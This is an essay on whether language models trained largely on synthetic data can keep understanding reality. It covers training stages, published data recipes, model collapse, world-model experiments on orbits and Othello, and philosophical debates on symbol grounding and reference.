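# Whether AI Systems Trained on Synthetic Data Can Understand Reality Without Ongoing Contact with Human Experience

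## Synthetic data and the question it raises

Synthetic data is training data produced by a model, a program or a simulator rather than recorded from people or the world. The practice is older than language models, but its present scale is new. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) traces it to 1947, when Richtmyer and von Neumann simulated the histories of imaginary neutrons. The paper reports that machine-reworded web text now commonly supplies language models with tens of billions to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and that high-quality human writing is not keeping pace with demand.

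The people who wrote older training text often had firsthand experience of what they described, such as living through a flood or paying rent. A model that generates training text has no such experience, and may itself have learned partly from text written by a model. This raises the worry that a model trained mainly on synthetic text will stop representing the world accurately, and that only a steady supply of human experience can prevent this. Judging that worry requires some knowledge of how text from any source shapes a model.

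### How a language model is made

A language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, which together assign a probability to every possible next token given the tokens so far. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write the probability of a whole text of T tokens as the product of these step-by-step predictions:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

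Training adjusts the parameters so that this product is high for the texts in the training set. Suppose one text contains the sentence "The river rose above the bridge", and the model gives "bridge" a probability of 0.25 after the first five words. The penalty for that step is the negative natural logarithm of 0.25, about 1.39. The training program adjusts the parameters to lower the penalty, which falls to 0.69 when the probability reaches 0.5. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the river rose or on whether a resident or another model wrote the sentence, so a text's origin can affect training only through its words.

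Developers call this long first stage pretraining. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published every stage and data set behind a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, so their account is a useful guide to the process. They pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. They then trained them on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, a stage called "midtraining". A shorter stage after that taught the models to handle long documents.

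A model trained only to predict the next token continues text fluently but does not reliably answer requests, so developers train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, they continue next-token prediction on examples of requests paired with good answers. In preference tuning, the training program takes two rated answers to the same request and makes the better-rated one more probable and the other less probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, each answer receives a reward, and the training program adjusts the parameters to favor answers with higher rewards. Software can assign the reward when the result can be checked, as with a sum or a program that must pass tests. When the result is a matter of taste, developers often collect human ratings and train a separate reward model to predict them, and that model assigns the reward.

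Machines can replace people at any of these points. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes how NVIDIA trained its largest open model with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then used more than ten specialized "teacher" models to guide it token by token on text it had produced.

### Where the information in synthetic data comes from

"Synthetic" describes who or what produced a text, not where its information came from. For this question, classifying texts by the source of their information is more useful.

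Much synthetic data is human text that a model has reworded or translated. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), a model rewrote real web documents as articles in the style of the English Wikipedia. The rewritten versions averaged 708 tokens, compared with 1,243 for documents in the source collection. Any accurate information about the world in such an article comes from either the person who wrote the original page or what the model had already learned.

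A model can also write with no source text to follow, or with only a seed. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) used a small model from Mistral to write textbook chapters of about 450 tokens each, often with exercises, with web documents serving only as seeds. The facts then come mostly from the generating model's parameters, and so indirectly from the text that model was trained on.

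There is no sharp line between rewording a text and writing freely from it. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) lists among its sources SYNTH, a data set of over 41 billion words generated from 58,698 Wikipedia and Wikibooks articles. That is roughly 700,000 words per article. The articles surely didn't contain that much information, so a data set's token count is not a reliable measure of the information in it.

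Some synthetic data is model output that has passed a check. NVIDIA generated questions and answers from excerpts of the Code of Federal Regulations, which contains United States administrative rules, and had a model judge whether each answer was correct. Greco and colleagues describe a pipeline that turns requests into database queries and uses a validator to test each query against the rules of the query language. The field calls both kinds of check verifiers, but they add quite different information. The validator applies the rules of a formal language, which hold regardless of what the generating model learned. A model acting as judge relies on its own training, so it may miss the generator's mistakes if both learned from the same text.

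The remaining source is a simulator or a formal system, where a program works out the content from rules. The simulated neutrons of 1947 are one example. Another is NVIDIA's legal data, which includes questions on whether "complete diversity" exists between the parties to a lawsuit, meaning that no plaintiff is a citizen of the same state as any defendant. A program fills a template with random names, states and causes of action, and a model rephrases some of the questions for variety. The people and lawsuits are invented, but the correct answer to each question follows from a real legal rule, so the data contains true information about American law.

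One data set can draw on several of these categories of source. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how NVIDIA, for its work on Indian languages, had a model translate English web documents and kept the translations that passed a quality check. People reviewed only a sample, mainly to improve the prompts and the automatic checks. The content comes from English-speaking web authors, a machine filters it, and human judgement affects most documents only through the design of the filter.

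### How much of it developers use

Published recipes vary widely in how much synthetic text they use. Olmo 3 is at the low end. Ettinger and colleagues describe its pretraining mixture as natural data from crawled sources. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), which compares several pretraining mixtures, lists Olmo 3's as 76.9% general web text, 12.6% academic papers, 7.1% code and 3.4% mathematics. Synthetic text comes in after pretraining, for instance as fine-tuning examples with long written-out reasoning before the answer.

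Arcee AI, an American developer, took the opposite approach with Trinity Large. Its data supplier, DatologyAI, generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) lists about 6.5 trillion tokens of reworded web text, about 1 trillion of text in other languages made by similar methods, and about 0.8 trillion of code. The rewording turned pages into question-and-answer form, gave them a more instructive tone, or condensed their content. The full mixture held 20 trillion tokens, and the model trained on 17 trillion of them. If every synthetic token went into that mixture once, synthetic text made up about two fifths of it.

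Soofi S, from a consortium of German research institutions, falls between the two. Droste and colleagues published a source-by-source account of its training data. Two collections of reworded web pages supply about a fifth of the main training pool of 23 trillion tokens, one made from the best-rated pages (10.9%) and one from the next tier down (9.2%). A further 5.9% comes from a largely synthetic collection of mathematics, science and encyclopedia-style text, repeated five times to reach that share. The developers chose to repeat this collection rather than use another 2.2 trillion tokens of ordinary human web text, which an automatic classifier had rated as medium quality. (The token counts come from the publishers of each data set and are approximate.) Soofi S still uses less synthetic web text than NVIDIA's recipe for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), on which its developers modeled it.

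In the recipes that use synthetic text heavily, most of it is reworded human text, and a smaller part is free writing. The share of rule-generated data is harder to estimate. The diversity questions, for example, are one of fifteen legal data sets that NVIDIA added to a 20-trillion-token corpus. Checked output matters most in reinforcement learning, where token share would be a poor measure of its influence because the model learns from the reward.

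Developers also reuse published synthetic data. About 70% of the 12.5 trillion tokens used to train the model in *Motif 3* (2026) come from NVIDIA's published collection, which includes synthetic data, and Soofi S was trained on much of the same material. If the rewording model introduced an error into those pages, the error could reach several models whose developers never worked together.

All of these figures come from developers who chose to publish them. As Droste and colleagues complain, most developers who release models disclose little about their training data beyond its total size, and the most capable commercial systems may not follow any of these recipes.

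### Three questions inside one

The worry from the start of this section can now be stated as an argument. Human text is connected to the world because people perceive the world and act in it. A model's text is connected to the world only through the human text behind it, and each further round of machine writing can weaken that connection. The measured form of this weakening is called model collapse. The world also keeps changing. Therefore, models will need people indefinitely.

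That conclusion combines three claims: that a model needs contact with the world, that this contact must come through people, and that it must continue. Someone could accept one of these claims and still dispute the next.

Suppose three models learn about a town on a river that floods. The first learns from residents' letters, the second from the first model's summary of those letters, and the third from the log of a water gauge under the bridge.

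Here, contact with the world means any channel through which facts about the world can change what a model learns. Contact is a matter of degree and always concerns particular facts. A rough test is to ask whether the training data would have been different if one fact had changed and the rest had stayed the same. Suppose a flood reached a town's church steps last March, and residents described it in letters. If the water had stopped at the quay, they would have written different letters, so the letters are in contact with that fact. A summary of the letters also passes the test if it mentions the church steps. If it says only that spring floods are common, a model trained on it has contact with the town's floods in general but not with last March's.

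The gauge passes the test easily, and it does better than the letters on water levels. It is also why the definition doesn't mention people. People built the gauge, chose where to mount it and decided what counts as zero, but whether it records 3.1 or 4.2 meters depends on the river, not on anyone's perception or judgement. Its log is therefore neither human data nor synthetic data, a possibility that the usual contrast between the two leaves out. The log contains only water levels, so it lacks everything else about the flood, such as who was frightened, what the lower quarter is called and whether the town blames the council. A model might get some of that through other instruments, and some of it perhaps only through people.

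Time is a separate matter again. Suppose the letters stop in 2015 and the town puts up a flood wall in 2019. A model trained on the old letters had real contact with the town through real people, and it will now be wrong about the church steps. A gauge log that ends in 2015 goes out of date just as surely. The possible combinations look like this:

| What the model learns from | Can the river's state change it? | Through people? | Renewed? |
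|---|---|---|---|
| Letters up to 2015 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Letters that keep arriving | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A model's summary of the old letters | Only where the summary kept the detail | Yes, indirectly | No |
| Gauge log up to 2015 | Yes | No | No |
| Live gauge | Yes | No | Yes |

Synthetic text can be new without adding information about the world, though the two are easy to confuse. A model could write a new summary of the old letters every morning, and no summary would mention the flood wall, because the letters don't. Synthetic data can add information when it is checked against the world. Suppose a model writes a hundred guesses at tomorrow's water level, and a day later we keep only those that match the gauge. The model wrote all the remaining guesses, so they are synthetic data by any definition, but checking them against the gauge adds information about the river that the letters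 didn't contain. A simulator of the river falls between these cases. It can produce floods that nobody has seen, but they follow the equations and measurements its builders gave it. If the builders left out the wall, the simulated water will flow as if the wall weren't there.

What would have to be done depends on which of the three claims are true. If models need the world but not people, then instruments, experiments and proof checkers could in principle replace human writers. If they need people but only once, a large archive of human writing from before machine text spread across the web might be enough, and preserving it becomes the urgent task. A model needs a lasting supply of human experience only if all three claims hold. The answer may also differ by subject, since a model with current information on water levels can still be far out of date on what the townspeople call their bridge.

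## What it takes to understand reality

Stated in full, the argument that models will need people indefinitely has four premises:

1. To understand reality, a system must have representations that are about real things and that answer to how those things are.
2. A language model gets this tie to real things only from data that people produced out of experience.
3. Data made by a model adds no tie of its own, and copying weakens the tie it inherits.
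4. The world and human life change, so even an intact tie goes out of date.

Therefore, a model trained mainly on synthetic data ceases to understand reality unless it has continuing contact with people.

The conclusion is stronger than the premises allow. The premises give reasons why the tie weakens and ages, but not why it would disappear. A model that knows the river town only as it was in 2015 still understands something about it. The argument therefore needs either a threshold below which understanding stops, or the weaker but still worrying conclusion that such a model understands less and less.

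The rest of the argument depends on premise 1, because if understanding requires no tie to real things, it hardly matters whether copying weakens that tie. The premise assumes that a model can have representations, and it requires that they be about real things and that the facts determine whether they are correct. Philosophers and researchers have disputed each of these claims.

### What counts as a representation

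A representation is an internal state that stands for something else. In a language model, the most likely candidates are activations, the temporary patterns of numbers that the network computes while it processes a text. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) collected five conditions for representation from rival philosophical theories. An internal state must carry information about what it represents and help cause the system's behavior. The system must reason with it in ways we would recognize from everyday psychology. The structure of the representations must mirror the structure of what they represent, and a selection process comparable to evolution must have produced them. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet all five conditions.

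One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a model that other researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They didn't give it the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained a probe, a much simpler program, to guess from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time.

A successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information, because the probe might have computed the board from a record of the moves. Researchers therefore edit the activations, for instance to turn a black square white, and check whether the model's next moves fit the edited board. Goldstein and Levinstein cite such studies as evidence that the internal states drive the output.

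That makes it hard to argue that language models represent nothing. Othello is an easy case, though, because the moves fully determine the state of the board. It is less clear what could make a pattern of activations represent one particular river.

### Reference and conceptual role

The best-known case against text-trained models comes from the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. In 2020 they imagined an octopus that learns to use words by eavesdropping on two people on land. It uses "coconut" correctly but couldn't pick out a coconut from other objects. Knowing which words tend to accompany "coconut" wouldn't help, because the octopus doesn't know what those words refer to either.

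*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) presents a thought experiment that I find harder to answer than the octopus one. Suppose the people who wrote the training text spoke a language with English grammar but very different meanings, and every statistical pattern in the text stayed the same. Training would plausibly produce exactly the same parameters, and so the same outputs. The parameters alone therefore can't determine what the words are about.

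Hattiangadi and Schoubye go further and conclude that a model's output has no meaning, although readers can gain knowledge by treating it as if it had one. If a model prints "A bat is stuck in the window", they hold that only a speaker's intention could settle whether the sentence is about an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and models lack such intentions. Part of their support for this looks weak. They write that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector (list of numbers) whichever kind of bat the text is about. That is true when processing starts, but as Goldstein and Levinstein explain, each layer of the network then updates the vector using the surrounding words, so by the last layer the vectors for the two kinds of bat can be quite different. This objection doesn't undermine the thought experiment, since both communities' texts would produce the same updated vectors.

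*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) argues for conceptual-role semantics, the view that words get their meaning from the relations between concepts rather than from reference. "Justice" has no object to point at, and nobody has ever seen a perpetual motion machine, yet people reason about both. Reference also falls short for ordinary objects like postage stamps. A country could make its stamps of clear glass, make them too small to see, or track them entirely online. Few people have considered these possibilities, but most would accept them all as stamps, because a stamp is roughly something you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. Its meaning lies in its relations to payment, letters and delivery. On this view, having the right relations allows a person to work out what a word refers to.

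Text contains a lot of information about such relations. Piantadosi and Hill cite work in which a model trained only on text recovered much of the structure of color space (which colors are close to which). They also cite evidence that a few examples linking words to the world let a model align its whole structure with the real one. If so, the octopus might need only a little experience of land to connect the words it has learned to the things they refer to.

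The best reply is that a structure can fit more than one subject. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use the word "and" as an example. A sentence joined by "and" is true only if both parts are true, and an electrical circuit that switches on only when both inputs are on has the same structure. Having this structure doesn't make the circuit mean "and". Similarly, a street map without names might fit two towns. A defender of conceptual roles can answer that a more detailed map fits fewer towns, and that a web of relations as large as a whole language may fit only one world. That is plausible, but the thought experiment about the altered English suggests that text alone can't guarantee a unique fit.

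*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that conceptual-role semantics traditionally requires sensitivity to inference and to the way concepts combine. On this view, a model that places "stamp" near "letter" must also infer that an unstamped letter may not arrive.

In *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, Havlík (2023) argues that machines really understand language rather than simulating understanding. He argues mainly against the philosopher John Searle, who in 1980 imagined himself in a room, answering questions in Chinese by following a rulebook for arranging characters. The answers would convince a native speaker, but Searle would understand none of them. He concluded that a computer has syntax (rules for handling symbols) but no semantics (meaning). Havlík replies that this division between syntax and semantics is artificial. Even to follow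 a rule mechanically, a machine must identify a symbol and register its position among the others, which he counts as minimal semantic content.

This does not seem enough to connect a system to the world. Identifying a character is different from knowing what it stands for. Hattiangadi and Schoubye note that the same type of network can process text, protein data or brain scans, and that nothing in its vectors shows which kind of data it has received.

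If internal relations were all that mattered, a model could have a coherent picture that wasn't about anything. The philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi accepts something close to this. In her view, a language model builds a self-contained world, "not the world as such but a world", rather than referring to the outside one. Denson, in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, doubts that the distinction between "the world" and "a world" makes sense. He draws on Donald Davidson, who argued against the idea that different minds could organize reality into separate worlds. Denson argues that a model's words concern, however imperfectly, the same world that people talk about.

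*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

I think Piantadosi and Hill have the stronger argument about meaning in general, but understanding reality takes more. A novel about an invented river town could teach a reader how "flood", "quay" and "council" relate to one another, but not whether a flood reached the steps of a real church. Piantadosi and Hill leave room for this, since they treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, relevant only to some concepts. Premise 1 therefore holds for claims about particular things, such as a specific river or last March's flood, but is much weaker for concepts like "prime number".

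On their account, the source of the text still matters. They explain that text can reveal human conceptual roles because those roles generated it, just as measurements of the moon's motion can reveal gravity because gravity generated the motion. By the same reasoning, text written by a model reveals the relations the model learned, including the wrong ones. Someone who accepts conceptual-role semantics should still worry about synthetic data, but the worry is now that it distorts the relations among concepts.

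(Causal theories of reference, on which a word refers through the history of its use, give a model another possible route to the world, and they bear mainly on premises 2 and 3.)

### Predicting data and modeling what produces it

Representations can answer to the facts in a shallow way or a deep one. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which let astronomers predict positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later derived those ellipses from a law that also applies to other problems:

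F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here F is the gravitational force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Both men could predict where a planet would be next month, but only Newton had a model of what causes the motion.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law of gravitation. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. To turn positions into tokens, they divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next token, using 109 million parameters and 20 billion tokens of data. One step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of guessing that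 the planet hadn't moved.

To find out what the model's predictions were based on, Vafa and colleagues tested how it extrapolated from a little new information. A physicist who knows Newton's laws can answer a new question about an orbit from a few measurements, because the laws identify which quantities matter. The researchers made 100 data sets of 100 examples each, in which the correct answer was a simple function of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each data set and compared its answers on new orbits with those of a reference program that received these quantities directly. The model often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

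The researchers also fine-tuned the model on the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. Next they fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force across thousands of simulated systems, and fed its predictions to a symbolic regression program, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. On five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the researchers gave the symbolic regression program the reference program's predictions instead, it recovered Newton's law all five times.

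That comparison isn't quite fair. The reference program received the masses, while the model had only positions, and a small planet's mass has almost no effect on its own path around a heavy sun. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by giving the model two true values from every test system in the formula test. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with masses drawn from the same range, and its implied law was still wrong.

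*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to the model's design. When training starts, each of the 7,000 bins has a random vector, so the model has no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001 and must learn the whole layout of space from examples. Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to try to read positions from the vectors of the trained model that Vafa's group had released. The fit was about 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which is too imprecise to show the shape of an orbit in detail. Without accurate distances, a model can hardly compute a force that depends on distance.

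They then trained their own transformers on continuous coordinates, with some random noise added so that the models learned to correct small errors. What these models learned depended on how much of the past they could use:

| Positions available to the model | Fit when a probe reads the force | Fit when a probe reads the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| Last 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
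| Last 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

Newton's law requires only two positions, which together determine where the planet is and how fast it is moving. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse, so the model given two had to find another method. The model given 100 positions fitted a curve instead, which works well with that many. This Keplerian model also made more accurate long-range predictions, because a fitted ellipse is less sensitive to noise. A developer choosing between the two models on prediction error alone would have picked the Keplerian one.

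This explains much of what Vafa's group found but doesn't overturn it. Liu and colleagues used simpler data, in which every sun had the same mass. They also measured what a probe can read from the model, whereas Vafa's group measured how well the model performs on a new task, and a model could pass one test and fail the other.

*The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) raises another possible objection, which is that invasive adaptation of a model corrupts the physics it has learned. If fine-tuning does this, a poor result afterwards might reflect the damage. Vafa and colleagues ran the same kind of test on Othello and found some evidence against such damage. The transformer's scores barely changed between 50 and 500 steps of fine-tuning, whereas steady damage should have lowered them.

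Their Othello results also qualify the evidence from Othello-GPT. The models' preferred moves were nearly always legal. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to reproduce the whole board, it often got squares wrong, yet the legal moves on its mistaken board frequently matched those on the real one. The model had kept about as much of the board as it needed to predict the next move. This knowledge was still useful, since a transformer that had first learned to predict moves reached 95.6% accuracy at judging which color had more tiles, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch.

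Vafa and colleagues ran a small version of the force test on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which had learned from large amounts of text about physics. For each of five simulated solar systems, they gave each model 450 positions and the true force at ten of them. Most of the models' estimates for the other positions were poor. The researchers didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces, so the models may have failed to recognize the problem rather than failed to apply the law. Newer systems have replaced all three, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

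The orbit experiment matters to the argument about synthetic data mostly because a program generated every position from Newton's laws, with no human author and almost no error. If a fact about the simulated planets had been different, the data would have been different too. By that test the model had nearly perfect contact with the planets, but it still failed to find the law. Good contact is therefore not enough for understanding, and when a model trained on synthetic text misunderstands something, the text may not be the cause.

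Whether Kepler's kind of knowledge counts as understanding is partly a matter of definition. Liu and colleagues call prediction "necessary but not sufficient", and they speculate that only a model of the mechanism can handle situations unlike anything in its training data. For example, a system that predicts the river's level tomorrow from the last hundred readings may do very well until the town builds a flood wall. If the system instead represented rainfall, slope and banks, it could predict the wall's effect once someone reported the wall. If that is right, the depth of a model's understanding affects how much new data it needs, and premise 4 is less of a problem for a model that has the mechanism right.

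### Four ways of losing touch

People who say a model has "lost touch with reality" may mean quite different failures, and contact with people would help with some more than others.

Rare facts can vanish. Suppose 3 of 10,000 residents' letters mention that the old mill's cellar connects to the river. A model learns from the letters and writes 1,000 new ones, mentioning the cellar at exactly the original rate. The chance that none of the new letters mentions it is 0.9997 to the power of 1,000, or about 74%. The next model, if it learns only from the new letters, will then have no trace of the cellar. This takes no error by the first model, only a limited number of letters. (The numbers are illustrative.)

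Words can stop referring to things. Suppose the residents call one of their two bridges "the Widow", and successive models mix up the two bridges until their descriptions of the Widow fit neither. A reader elsewhere would notice nothing wrong because the sentences are still fluent, but it is no longer clear that the name refers to a bridge. Hattiangadi and Schoubye make a similar point about copying. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* keeps the meaning of the original because the machine preserves the text, while a handwritten copy full of serious errors might not. But they think even the first language model's output has no meaning of its own, so on their view there is no gradual loss of meaning.

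Facts can become outdated even when they are copied correctly. A perfect copy of the letters that stop in 2015 would still leave out the flood wall built in 2019. Careful filtering of the old letters can't fix this, because they contain no inconsistencies.

A resident's letter about a flood can describe standing in a dark kitchen in cold water up to the knees, and a model can learn to write such descriptions without ever feeling cold. Whether understanding a flood requires having felt something similar is a separate dispute. But synthetic data can't be the reason a model lacks felt experience, since a model trained only on residents' letters would lack it too. If understanding requires the feeling, a steady supply of human writing would not provide it, because more letters would only add more descriptions.

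## Whether words written by machines still refer to real things

If models keep mixing up the town's two bridges, the name "the Widow" may stop referring to either of them. Whether it does depends on what connected the name to a bridge. That connection may depend on what speakers know, so that anyone using the name must be able to describe the bridge or pick it out. Or it may depend on the name's history, in which case a speaker can know almost nothing about the bridge. A model that has learned only from other models does badly by the first standard and may do quite well by the second, so premises 2 and 3 of the argument depend heavily on which standard is right.

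### A dictionary and an octopus

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the classic statement of the worry that a machine's words don't refer to anything in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He compared the machine to someone trying to learn Chinese, as a first language, from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more Chinese characters, so the learner could memorize the whole book without discovering that one entry is about horses. Harnad thought that the AI programs of his day, which rearranged symbols according to explicit rules, were in the same position, and that any meaning in their output came from the people who read it. He proposed connecting some of the symbols to the senses. A learner who can recognize horses and stripes, and knows the words for them, can then learn "zebra" from a definition alone.

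Language models compute with vectors instead of rule-governed symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that vectors raise the same problem, because a list of numbers recording how tokens occur together is no more obviously about horses than a string of characters is.

In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad denied that ChatGPT understands, though he admitted that its abilities had surprised him and that nobody can fully explain them. He suspected that very large bodies of text have regularities that help a model. He still held that learning from words depends on learning through the senses, since a definition helps only someone who already understands the words in it. By that reasoning, if a program used one dictionary to write another, the new one would give a learner more words but still no way to connect the word "horse" to actual horses.

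Bender and Koller's eavesdropping octopus has better material than a dictionary because it listens to people using language. In their story, two castaways on neighboring islands send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. Once the octopus has learned which signals tend to follow which, it cuts the cable and answers the castaways itself. Bender and Koller expected it to fail eventually, for instance when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that language models often answer such questions plausibly, and they change the story so that the castaways never notice the switch. Their version is harder to judge because, even if every answer is useful, it remains unclear whether the octopus's signals are about coconuts or whether the castaways supply that meaning themselves.

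Suppose a second octopus listens only to the first. If the first octopus's signals don't refer to anything, the second can't inherit any reference from them. If they do refer to coconuts, something other than direct experience of coconuts makes them do so, and the second octopus might acquire it too.

### How a name reaches its bearer

In lectures he gave in 1970 and later published as *Naming and Necessity*, the philosopher Saul Kripke described what might connect a name to the thing it refers to. Somebody first attaches the name to a thing, as parents do when they name a baby. People who know the baby use the name in front of people who don't, and those people pass it on. Each new user intends to use the name for whatever the previous speaker used it for. Someone at the far end of this chain can therefore refer to that person, perhaps centuries after their death, while knowing hardly anything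 about them. The chain continues only if each new user has this intention, so a man who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark has started a new chain.

In 1981, Hilary Putnam described an ant that crawls across a patch of sand and happens to leave a line that looks like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill or a picture of him, so no causal chain connects the line to him, and most people would say that the ant has not depicted him. One thing can therefore look like another without being about it.

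Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, adapt Putnam's case to sentences. At a picnic, the tracks of some ants spell out "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". A friend, Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends a text message with the same words. Luke has made a claim and the ants have not. His claim is false, because Kurt Gödel proved the theorem, but it can only be false in this way if "Peano" in his message refers to Peano. Luke couldn't tell Peano from Gödel, and the one thing he believes about Peano, which he has just read, is true of Gödel instead. So neither knowledge nor recognition can tie his word to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude, with Kripke, that the word's history does.

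The same seems to hold for words like "water". Putnam imagined a planet just like ours except that its rivers contain another compound, XYZ, which looks and tastes like water. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, people on both believed the same things about what they called "water", but each population was talking about the liquid in its own rivers.

This gives a reply to Hattiangadi and Schoubye's thought experiment about the altered English, which suggested that a model's parameters alone don't determine what its words refer to. Externalists, who hold that reference depends partly on facts outside the speaker, can agree. Likewise, the beliefs of the people on the two planets don't determine what their words refer to. A model trained on ordinary English and one trained on the altered English would have the same parameters but different histories, and those histories could determine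 what each model's words refer to.

Speakers also rely on one another. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but someone who points to an elm and calls it a beech is still wrong. Putnam's explanation is that ordinary speakers defer to people who know about trees.

Mandelkern and Linzen use these cases against the argument that a model can't refer to real things because it has access only to the form of words. They say the words in its training text have histories that lead back to real things, and that a model, like Luke, doesn't need access to those histories to refer to those things. Their last case is Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the outside is a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. If Izzy learned to send messages like "Get me out of here!" and the sentence about Peano, most people would presumably accept that he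 refers to Peano.

Izzy is a weaker case than Luke because readers know that he is human and readily credit him with wanting and meaning things. Part of the case's appeal may come from this assumption, but whether a model can want or mean anything is in dispute.

### Whether a model can keep a reference

Kripke requires each speaker to intend to keep a name's reference, and a chain of models might fail to meet this requirement. Mandelkern and Linzen consider several versions of it. The strongest requires a speaker to intend the name to refer to whoever fits their main beliefs about its bearer. Luke's case rules out this version, which would make him refer to Gödel. A weaker version requires only an intention to use the name for whatever its history in the community makes it refer to. If that intention required thoughts about reference and communities, even this version would be too demanding,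 because small children refer without such thoughts. The remaining option is an implicit intention to use words as other people do.

Luke and the children have that intention, and the ants don't. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models have it. Someone could argue that intending requires consciousness or goals of one's own, and that models have neither. Mandelkern and Linzen warn only against holding a model to a higher standard than a child.

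Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a model's words refer, not whether the model itself refers to something by using them. Separating these questions removes part of the difficulty. The name "Peano" on a photocopied page refers to Peano, even though the photocopier intends nothing. The question about words is the one that matters for synthetic data, because the next model trains on the words.

In Kripke's account, the intention also excludes cases like the aardvark, and training partly does the same. If a model used "Napoleon" for an aardvark in ordinary contexts, training would penalize it at almost every occurrence of the name in the training text. This pressure keeps the model's use of the name close to the established one, whether or not the pressure amounts to an intention.

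But it can't do everything an intention does. Suppose a history of the river town mentions two men called John Smith, a miller and a ferryman, and a reader confuses them. Once she learns of the mistake, she can usually say which one she meant. A model can confuse them too, but there may be no fact about which one it meant. A photocopier doesn't have this problem because it never combines two sources into a new sentence. So a model probably preserves what a name refers to when its uses all trace back to one person or thing, but may not when the name has been used for several and they have been confused.

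Mandelkern and Linzen mention another account of how a model's words could refer, which Lederman and Mahowald proposed in 2024. On that account, models don't belong to our speech community, but their words refer because the models are causally sensitive to whether their data is intelligible. A model would then not need intentions of its own. But text that a model generated can be intelligible even when its names are made up, so intelligibility can't distinguish names of real things from made-up ones.

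### Two conditions on internal states

Coelho Mollo and Millière start from the internal states of a model, where Kripke started from words. They want to know whether some pattern of activations can be about uranium or elections regardless of how anyone reads the output. In the final version of their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), they set two conditions, both of which a state must meet:

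1. The state must "stand in appropriate causal-informational relations to the world".
2. Some process of selection in its past must have given it "the function of carrying this information".

A model trained on text meets the first condition indirectly. People perceive things and write about them, and the text varies with what they perceived. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people often depend on such indirect links too. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but testimony connects them to it, so their thoughts about it still refer to the real substance. On this view, a language model is another link in the chain of testimony. In a later blog post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière grant that relying entirely on indirect links makes a model substantially different from animals and people, who also have direct links.

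The second condition is needed because many things carry information about something without representing it, as smoke does about fire. Unlike smoke, a representation can be mistaken, so there must be something it is supposed to do. Coelho Mollo and Millière borrow their account of this from the philosophy of biology. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts helped their owners survive by pumping it, which is why hearts still exist. Likewise, a nerve cell that evolution selected for detecting edges misrepresents when it fires and no edge is there. Learning can also select states, within the life of a single system.

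On this view, representation depends on history. If a random number generator happened to produce exactly the parameters of a trained model, the resulting model's states would have no history of selection. They would therefore represent nothing, however good the model's answers were, just as the line traced by Putnam's ant represents nothing.

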